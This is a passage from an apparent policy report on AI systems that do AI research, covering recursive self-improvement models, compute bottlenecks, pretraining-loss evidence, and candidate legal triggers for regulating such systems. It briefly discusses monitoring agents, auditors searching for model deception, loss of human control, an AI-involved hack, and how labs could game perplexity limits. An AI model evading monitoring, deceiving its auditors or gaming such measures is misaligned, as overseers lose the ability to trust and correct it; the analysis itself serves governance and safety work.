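Speed can be a problem even if every system does exactly what researchers ask, because new abilities may arrive faster than governments, companies and the public can respond. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, for example, and the duties for Annex III uses will not apply until December 2027, more than six years later. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball estimates that the leading labs were releasing new models every three to four months and that, even on a cautious view, automated research might cut this to one or two months. At that rate, each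 lab would release 36 to 72 new models in six years instead of 18 to 24.

The remaining route is the concentration of power. Ball expects each leading lab's effective workforce to grow, "almost entirely behind closed doors", from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems. Toner and colleagues add that faster research may widen the gap between a lab's internal models and the ones it sells, which would leave outsiders less able to manage the risks. A lab could gain great power over competitors, customers and governments this way without any accident. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this, because it requires deaths, injuries or property damage.

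Of the three example systems, the training grader matters mainly because the models it helps train can inherit its flaws, and the research agent matters mainly for its effects on speed and power. The coding agent contributes in all three ways, but its effect is easier to limit because people review its changes one at a time.

### The feedback argument from Good to Eth and Davidson

The strongest claims about AI development depend on how fast it goes and on the possibility that progress will compound. I. J. Good argued in 1964 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also design better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He did not consider how much harder each improvement might be than the one before. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, even very able machines will make slower and slower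 progress.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a system that could handle the whole cycle of AI research, from posing a question to training and testing the new model. They argue that AI could become much more capable through better software alone, running on the chips a lab already has. This is their response to sceptics, who often object that chips take years to design and manufacture.

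Whether using AI to build AI leads to self-reinforcing progress depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much AI ability a lab gets from a fixed amount of computing. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so each doubling takes as much work as everything before it.

In the simplest model, AI does all the research and the hardware never changes. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

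1. For efficiency to double once more, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
2. Doubled efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in time: each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

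Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, the next doubling requires about 1.78 times as much work, done at twice the speed, so it takes about 10.7 months. If r is 0.8, it requires about 2.38 times as much work and takes about 14.3 months. If r is exactly 1, each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, done at twice the speed, so every doubling takes 12 months.

Small differences in r add up over repeated doublings. The table extends the same calculation to ten, which would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

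| r | Next doubling after one of 12 months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33.9 months | About 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 2.5 years |

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range for r from the lowest to the highest value in the table, with a central value of 1.2. The outcomes across that range run from progress that almost stops to progress that leaves governments hardly any time to react. Eth and Davidson likewise conclude only that the feedback "could overcome diminishing returns", which in this model means r could be above 1.

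The two papers' evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it may not apply to a lab run by agents. The papers also don't independently support each other, because both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. In addition, r would not stay fixed forever, because software must eventually approach some limit to what a given chip can do.

Davidson and Houlden's fuller model allows for such limits, for an initial jump in speed when full automation arrives, and for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten. These estimates are guesses about what would follow full automation, not predictions of when, or whether, a lab will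 achieve it.

### Whether a shortage of computing would break the loop

The simple model treats research as labour alone and leaves out compute. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a test may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. In a lab with a million research agents and no spare chips, the agents would wait a long time to run their tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

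Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up labour about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. Part of any model's ability comes from the computing used to train it, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding software improvements, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten.

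Under the same assumption, doubling the AI workforce in the simple model with a fixed number of experiments would raise research output by a factor of only about 1.41. At r = 1.2, the second doubling would then take about 15.1 months instead of 10.7, so progress would slow. Progress would speed up only if r were above 2.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If each doubling in efficiency also lets the lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips, the figure returns to 10.7 months. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as the compute needed for AI labour. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, which Eth and Davidson treat as another obstacle that a lab might work around.

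Some improvements show their value only at large scale, so small, cheap experiments would miss them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A lab whose computing power stopped growing would never get the larger gain. Davidson accepts that this weakens the feedback argument, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs hardly grow between measurements. He is guessing about company practice and asks the companies to publish the data.

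Although Davidson co-authored the feedback argument, his response to METR's autumn study of Anthropic is cautious. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the view that computing power holds research back from the start, but not the view that it does so later, which he always considered more plausible. He now expects full automation sooner, but raises his estimate of runaway progress only moderately.

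### The record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has since published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the fragment that comes next. This evidence about speed does not depend on staff opinions or on benchmarks that models soon outgrow. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction and that later training puts it to use.

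*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

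The change is striking, but "seven times faster" is a poor summary of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement in those years came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, which the measure leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. The recent rate therefore looks especially fast partly because pretraining loss had barely improved before then.

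The measurement may also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small sample and that it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into fragments.

Even if the acceleration is real, AI need not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble enlarging its pretraining runs for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around the start of the acceleration as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but treats it as the default until someone offers a better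 one. Because a backlog runs out, the explanation will become much less plausible if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027.

Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they turn longer output into better results, so a gain in prediction may not produce an equal gain on the capability indexes.

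### Evidence of a speed-up and evidence of compounding

METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. *Bot Mutiny* adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the public part of the evidence could have another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks similar, so it could be the same one-off gain arriving a year later.

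Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this account. Progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

METR's view of the cause deserves more weight than nostalgebraist's because METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, most of it redacted from the public report. The distinction nostalgebraist draws is important either way. A single doubling in speed, however large its effects, leaves a lab progressing at a faster but constant rate, whereas the feedback argument predicts that the rate will keep rising. The public evidence for a continuing rise is still thin.

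Estimates of algorithmic progress, the gain from better methods rather than more chips, differ widely too. Kaplan writes that it has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

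Much of the difference probably comes from what each estimate covers. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, in runs of up to 10^19 operations, about one ten-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Their split between gains from data and gains from design still helps show which systems deserve attention. If most gains come from data, a model that filters or grades training material could contribute more to the next generation than a research agent looking for a new architecture.

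### Why the experts may go on disagreeing

Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about where automation would lead, and Toner and colleagues traced much of this to different pictures of how research works. Some participants imagined AI making research 20% more productive, then ten times, then a thousand times, as each gain helped remove the next obstacle. Others accepted that AI might automate nearly everything but expected discoveries to require so many resources that progress would level off anyway. In a third picture, the tasks AI could not do held back the whole process, much as human code review now limits Anthropic's engineers. In a fourth, people kept finding new kinds of work that only they could do, so research went very fast with humans still at the centre.

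Each side can also explain away the other's evidence. When a model fails at something simple, such as using a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a basic limit, while believers see poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over another research task, believers expect it to take over the next one sooner, while sceptics answer that this one was unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, so it may be hard to detect a coming intelligence explosion or to rule one out.

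The workshop took place more than a year before METR's study, and the study has had much the effect predicted there. Cotra thinks a doubling at Anthropic could compound into superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) within about a year, if the trend is naively extended. nostalgebraist sees the same doubling as the late arrival of an old technique. Forecasts have moved despite this disagreement. METR's *Notes* include a February 2026 model by Kwa that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. By November, Mowshowitz was writing that a simple extrapolation gave less than a year until full recursive self-improvement.

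The participants agreed that intelligence explosions are possible and that governments should prepare for them now. They differed widely on how to rank these scenarios among AI's other risks. Their agreement is a reason to gather information and make plans, but it does not establish that developing AI is the most consequential use of AI.

### Human and organisational limits

A lab could automate all its research and still change the outside world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI progress will. Hospitals have to retrain staff, companies have to redesign jobs, and courts have to decide who is liable. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove such obstacles, which they call technological determinism.

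Their position has moved closer to the other side's than its reputation suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained tools. The 2026 essay calls advanced AI transformative and takes the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. It also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence against the risks. They see alignment as only one of these, and society's resilience as the most neglected.

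Toner and colleagues identify two technical questions on which much of this depends. If AI systems can learn a new job from little data, skill at AI research may quickly turn into skill at medicine or manufacturing. If a field requires long chains of real experiments, each based on the last, even a very capable system has to wait for the results. A clinical trial, for example, has to follow its patients for months or years, while an agent can test a training method overnight. Such delays would give governments time to act after a lab had automated its research, if they knew about it.

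The gradualist argument is strong against the claim that faster AI research would transform the whole economy at once, but weaker against the other routes to harm. Even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, a flaw in a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people if the lab swaps that model into a chatbot they already use. A cyberattack can do damage even if its victim has not reorganised to use AI. Slow institutions may even make the concentration of power worse, because the lab can change faster than the bodies that are supposed to check it.

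Ball shares this uncertainty and proposes a modest policy. His most cautious scenario is still a large jump in the pace of progress, and his most dramatic is superintelligence within a few months to two years of serious automation. Yet in Hyperdimensional he opposes detailed safety standards for now, because he doubts that officials could write good ones and thinks bad ones could make the labs less safe. He would have independent private organisations, under federal oversight, verify that labs do what they claim, much as auditors check a company's accounts. He warns that these organisations could become too close to the industry, charge more than new companies can afford, or reduce their checks to a formality.

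His argument shows that agreeing on the importance of a use does not settle how strictly to regulate it. It also has a weakness, which he partly concedes. A lab that has promised little about its research agents would easily pass verification against its own promises.

### Benefits, including safety research

AI development is risky because a change to one model can affect everyone who uses it or products built on it, and its benefits are large for the same reason. A cheaper training method can lower the price of every product built on the model, and a fix for one kind of dishonesty can reach every user.

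AI development also includes much of the work meant to make AI safe. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one did safety research, and OpenAI relies on models to monitor its agents because people could not read all their actions. The training grader may itself be the safeguard. A rule that slowed every use of AI in building AI would slow this safety work too, and a lab might respond by monitoring less. Eth and Davidson, who take the danger of runaway progress seriously, want labs to install strong technical safeguards before they automate research, and some of that preparation will need AI.

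Automation may not help safety as much as it helps capability. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is one reason. A lab can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but measuring whether a model would behave well in an untested situation is much harder. If agents are best at problems with a clear score, they may speed up capability work more than safety work. Competition could widen the difference. OpenAI, for example, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The benefits are therefore a good argument against a broad ban, but a weaker one against asking a lab how much of its automated research goes into safety.

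### Comparison with weapons, cyberattack and biology

Three obvious rivals to building other AI as the most consequential use of AI are using it in military weapons, to break into computer systems, and to help make biological weapons. The table compares all four uses by how bad the worst case could be, what grounds there are for thinking it likely, whether people could undo the harm, and what law already applies.

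| Use | Severity | Likelihood | Reversibility | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | Loss of human control over AI; a flaw in every product built on a model | Labs already use AI heavily; experts disagree about runaway progress | A lab can withdraw a model from sale, but not stolen or published weights | Rules for the most capable models; the EU's high-risk list does not name the use |
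| Military weapons | Mass killing, or escalation between states | Armed forces already use AI to help select targets | Deaths are permanent, and an escalation may be hard to stop | The law of armed conflict; the AI Act excludes purely military systems |
| Cyberattack | Long failures of hospitals, power or payments | AI models have already broken into real organisations | Victims can often restore systems, but cannot take back stolen data | Criminal law on hacking, plus rules for the most capable models |
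| Biological weapons | A pandemic that kills millions | An attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a model's advice | Deaths are permanent, and a pathogen may keep spreading | The Biological Weapons Convention, controls on pathogens, plus rules for the most capable models |

Cyberattack has a much clearer record of actual harm than AI development, as the breach of Hugging Face showed, and people have already died in wars where armies used AI to choose targets. AI development is a serious candidate when uses are judged by how severe the harm could be. Toner and colleagues quote a warning by leading researchers that losing control of autonomous AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". But experts disagree about this forecast, whereas pandemics have happened many times.

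The harms from the rival uses also overlap. Toner and colleagues point out that faster AI research could put hacking and bioweapons within reach of more people. If a research agent speeds up the development of a model that then helps someone make a pathogen, the harm belongs in both rows of the table. Counting every such harm under AI development would rank it first almost by definition, but would not help much in deciding where a safeguard does the most good. Controls on the research agent would not reduce the hacking ability of existing models, and a safeguard against bioweapons is worth having however the model was developed.

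The last column shows the clearest difference between AI development and the other uses. Hacking a company and making a biological weapon are crimes whether or not the attacker uses AI. A lab that hands its research to AI agents breaks no comparable rule, and may have to tell an authority little or nothing about it if the work falls outside the EU and state laws. That gap is a better argument for legal attention than a ranking of the dangers.

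The evidence makes it plausible that heavily automated AI research has more influence over the future than any other single use of AI, but it does not establish that this use will cause the most harm. Estimates of r range from values that imply fading progress to values that imply an explosion, and the recent speed-up has more than one reasonable explanation. A use does not have to be the most consequential of all to be listed in law. Annex III covers software that marks exams, where a mistake harms one student at a time. The case for listing a grader that shapes a model with hundreds of millions of users is at least as strong, even if r turns out to be 0.8.

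## Defining a category for AI development: what should trigger it

The obvious way to give AI development its own category in EU law is to add it to Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission can amend that list itself, but under Article 7 a new use must belong to one of the eight areas already in the annex and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

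AI development is not in any of the eight areas. Critical infrastructure comes closest, and the Commission could perhaps add AI that writes control software for power grids. That entry would cover the coding agent only when it wrote such software, and it would never cover the training grader.

The harm condition is easier to meet for some risks than for others. A grader that teaches a model to give confident wrong answers endangers anyone who asks that model about medicines. Faster progress, or one lab's growing power over its competitors, does not directly endanger anyone's health, so the Commission would have to argue that these eventually harm fundamental rights.

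A new area therefore needs legislation. This is still true after the European Union's July 2026 amendments, which left Article 7 and Annex III unchanged. Under the amended Article 97, the Commission keeps its power to add uses until August 2029, and the power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also block a particular addition within three months, or six if it asks for more time.

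Article 112, which the amendments also left unchanged, requires the Commission to check every year whether Annex III needs changes. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether the annex needs new areas. The Commission could recommend an area for AI development in that report, but only the Parliament and the Council could enact it. They can act quickly. The Omnibus was in force eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. But it mostly postponed or reduced duties, and a law that added duties would probably meet more resistance.

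The Commission has more freedom under the rules for general-purpose models. It can change the compute threshold for systemic risk and update the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model. If "updating" allows a new criterion, the Commission could make a model's role in building other models a ground for designation. This might cover a specialised model behind a research agent, but the duties would apply to the model and not to how the lab uses it.

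### Six systems for testing a rule

A legislature writing a new category has to choose its trigger, the fact that brings a system or company under the rule. The trigger could be the use itself, a model's ability, its training compute, the company, or the speed of progress. A good trigger should work for the three example systems and for three harder cases:

- A firm with 20 employees uses a public coding assistant to write training code for a small speech model for hearing aids. The assistant runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
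- A university lab has an agent, built on a freely downloadable model, run hundreds of small training experiments. It publishes the results.
- A safety team has an automated auditor question new models and search their logs for signs of deception. Its reports go to people, and its scores never enter training.

Suppose one lab uses all three example systems and the auditor, and spends $10 billion a year on AI research. All four run on an unreleased model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. No test shows that this model could replace the lab's researchers. The lab's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a broad capability index over the past two years as over the two years before.

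The category should include systems that can change a leading lab's models or steer its research. The three example systems meet that standard, and the other three do not. The auditor is the most debatable case because it changes nothing itself, but if it overlooks a deceptive model, the lab may release that model.

### The use itself

> An AI system is in the category if anyone uses it to research, write code for, train, evaluate or supervise another AI model.

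A rule triggered by how a system is used would cover a grader used to train other AI, even if the grader runs on a small, cheap model. It would not cover a chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays, however capable the underlying model is. The rule would also fit the AI Act, which already sorts systems by use.

California's November recommendations on transparency about automated AI research point in this direction. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed version, although it aims to slow AI progress rather than to classify systems. Each company would log every computing job with its chip-hours, user, model, data and type of work. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20%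 with one.

The draft rule is far too broad. It covers the hearing-aid firm, the university, the auditor and every student who asks a chatbot to fix a training script. Counting only the provider's intended purpose would exclude most of these, but it would also let a lab avoid the rule by describing its coding agent as a general programming tool.

Dean and Larsen's method would separate the auditor from the research agent. Work that serves both purposes is harder to classify. A grader that rewards honest answers makes a model both safer and easier to sell, and a method for supervising stronger models may also help train them. A company under pressure would label such work as safety. Dean and Larsen accept that basic logging could not withstand this pressure, but they argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

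### An ability threshold

> A model and every system that runs on it fall into the category once independent tests show that the model could do the work of a lab's research staff at comparable cost.

An ability threshold tracks danger more closely than a label or a budget, and a lab cannot avoid it by renaming its agent or training more efficiently. The leading companies already use thresholds of this kind, so a legislature would not have to invent one. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others defines recursive self-improvement in a similar way, as the point when AI fully automates AI research, and lists it among the challenges California still has to address.

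However, a threshold at full automation would take effect late. It would not cover a research agent that does 90% of the work, or any of the three example systems today. A lower threshold would take effect earlier, but it would require tests that can distinguish between strong models, and the companies' own tests keep becoming too easy to show the difference. The rule also excludes weak models with influential roles, such as a small model used as a grader in training.

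When a model crosses the threshold, the rule covers everything that runs on it. The auditor, the research agent and the holiday chatbot would then all have the same status.

### Training compute

> A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is in the category, with every system that runs on it.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to check. A lab can forecast it before a run starts, and chip orders and electricity bills provide evidence of how much the lab used. California and New York already use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU uses 10^25.

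Kaplan's December 2026 post weakens the case considerably, because most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the two totals are broadly comparable.

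The California and New York laws do not apply a lab's duties on internal use to models below the compute threshold. The test lab would send California no summary of the risks from using its research agent, because the agent's model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The laws do not cover a company at all if all its models are below the threshold, whatever its revenue. Anthropic may well still be covered, because "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the same post thinks Mythos and Fable may be among them.

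The threshold also becomes less useful each year. If training becomes six times as efficient annually, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. After about 15 months, it will take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 too. Patel and Han's experiments imply a slower rate, a little under twofold a year, at which falling below the EU's threshold would take more than three and a half years.

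Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring the test lab's model back in, but the legislature would soon have to lower it again. backslashN also argues that if frontier models need less computing than outsiders believed, international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters could miss a dangerous model trained on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

The draft rule also covers the wrong system. It includes the hearing-aid firm's small project, because the firm's assistant runs on a model above the threshold, but it leaves out the leading lab's research agent.

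### The company

> Every AI system that a company uses in-house is in the category if the company and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year.

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for company-based regulation of frontier AI in 2025, and suggested spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Much of the risk comes from how a lab operates, including who can access the model weights and how closely staff monitor their agents. A rule that applies to the company covers all of these practices. The lab does not have to decide which of its agents count as research agents, or decide again when it changes the model behind an agent.

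Financial law already places duties on whole companies, regardless of what they sell. Hyperdimensional gives the example of Walmart, which must publish accounts because investors can buy its shares. It also reports that auditors' fees average less than 0.10% of a listed company's revenue, so such a duty need not be expensive.

Spending is a better measure than revenue because it would include well-funded start-ups that have no sales and so fall outside most of SB 53. But the exact figure matters, and Ziosi and others count the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

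A company-based rule still misses the newcomer that gets good results for $900 million, and it gives a lab a reason to move research to an unaffiliated contractor. Inside a large company, it covers far too much, including the holiday chatbot and the auditor.

A law can also cover the right company without covering the right event. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California did not consider the Hugging Face breach reportable under SB 53, although the law applied to OpenAI.

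### The measured speed of progress

The category covers the AI systems a company uses to build and test models for as long as the company's best model is improving more than twice as fast as in the previous two years.

A trigger based on the speed of research addresses the outcome people fear most, research that accelerates beyond anyone's control. The regulator does not need to know which agents a lab runs, and a lab whose agents do little to speed up its research has no new duties.

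OpenAI has made the best-known proposal for pacing AI by a common yardstick. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested yardstick, from Pachocki, is perplexity, which expresses pretraining loss in another form:

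loss = the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

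Pachocki proposed limits on the level of loss, which labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits would control speed only by making labs wait. A law could instead use the same record of loss to measure the rate of progress, and take effect when loss falls unusually fast.

Kaplan shares the aim and writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarises these drawbacks with his figures.

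One known problem is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149).

A lab can also change a model's perplexity without changing what the model can do, by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one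 or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A limit on loss could therefore make labs depend more on systems like the training grader without any change in the official measure.

These objections are strong against using loss as the only measure, but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which was to base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan himself would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The bigger difference is over who checks the figures. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the labs.

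Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults, as one part of a wider scheme in which a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that researchers would keep finding better training methods during a pause, so that a lab that later broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could advance very quickly. They also think it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

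Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.90 at one lab is not equivalent to 0.90 at another. oaoage reports that the slopes can still be compared. Loss is therefore more suitable for a speed trigger than for a shared limit, unless someone builds a common test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily.

Other measures of speed also have problems. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew 90% faster from April 2024. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A trigger set at 1.5 times the old pace would have been met on the first measure but not the second. It would also have been met before agents were doing much of the research.

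A trigger based on the speed of progress also responds late. The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, so a trend only appears after several models. If a lab finishes a model every three months and the rule needs three of them, the lab may work at the new pace for most of a year before the rule applies. The rule also compares a lab's pace with its previous two years, so a lab that doubles its pace and keeps it there will leave the category once the fast years become the baseline.

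Small companies can meet the test by accident. If the hearing-aid firm copies a published method and its speech model improves three times as fast as before, its coding assistant enters the category, while the leading lab stays out because its progress is only 1.9 times as fast as before.

### What each rule gets wrong

The table shows each draft rule's mistakes on the six systems.

| Trigger | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded | What would change the result |
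|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Public assistant at the small firm, university agent, auditor | None | Counting only the provider's stated purpose would remove the public assistant, and perhaps the coding agent |
| Ability | None | Coding agent, research agent, training grader | If the lab's model crossed the threshold, all three would enter, and so would the auditor |
| Compute | Public assistant at the small firm | Coding agent, research agent, training grader | A line at 10^25 would add all three and the auditor |
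| Company | Auditor | None | If the lab spent just under $1 billion, all its systems would leave |
| Speed | Public assistant at the small firm | Coding agent, research agent, training grader | If the lab's pace rose from 1.9 to 2.1 times, all three would enter, and so would the auditor |

The company rule makes the fewest mistakes here, partly because the lab spends ten times the threshold. The ability rule would do better in a test with several newcomers that spend little.

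### Which combinations repair which failures

Adding a second trigger with "and" can remove systems from a category but never add any, while adding one with "or" does the reverse. The use rule includes too many systems, so it needs a second trigger joined by "and". The compute rule includes some systems it shouldn't and misses others it should cover, so it needs more than one change.

A trigger based on both use and company would cover only AI development at companies above the spending line. It would exclude the hearing-aid firm, the university and the holiday chatbot, but still cover all three example systems and the auditor. The rule could exclude the auditor by covering only systems that change a model's weights or training code, or that choose experiments. But a lab could then split its training grader into a scoring tool inside the category and a monitor outside it, and the monitor's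 failures might matter as much as the scoring tool's.

The trigger could also combine use with the compute used to train the model that the system is helping to build. This would exclude the university and the hearing-aid firm without anyone looking at their accounts, and it would include a newcomer that spends little but trains a large model. Regulators would still need to lower the threshold regularly. The EU's rules for general-purpose models partly address this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities, but someone then has to test the model or argue about what it can do.

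If the company rule applied when either spending or ability was high enough, it would cover the lab that builds a very capable model for $900 million. It would not cover a weak grader at such a lab, because neither the lab's spending nor the grader's ability would be high enough. Only a rule that use alone could trigger would cover the grader, and that rule would also cover the university and the hearing-aid firm again.

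A trigger that requires a company to exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does for its duties on large developers, excludes the hearing-aid firm. It still doesn't cover the three example systems in the test lab, because their model is below the compute threshold and adding a revenue requirement can't bring them in.

Speed works better as a second test than as the test for entering the category. A company above the spending threshold would report its progress from the start, and stricter duties would begin when its pace passed a set figure. The regulator would then already have the earlier results it needed for comparison, and the hearing-aid firm would never enter the category. Measuring pace against a fixed baseline would stop a fast lab from dropping out after two years. Measuring loss alongside a capability index would reveal gains from reinforcement learning,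 but the regulator would need a rule for cases where the two measures disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

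## Choosing the duties: from reporting to prohibition

A new legal category would not affect the research agent until a law attached duties to it. The mildest American proposals would require giving officials a few figures, and the strictest would imprison anyone who builds a banned system. None of the federal bills is known to have passed. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

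### Reporting, and officials who can use the reports

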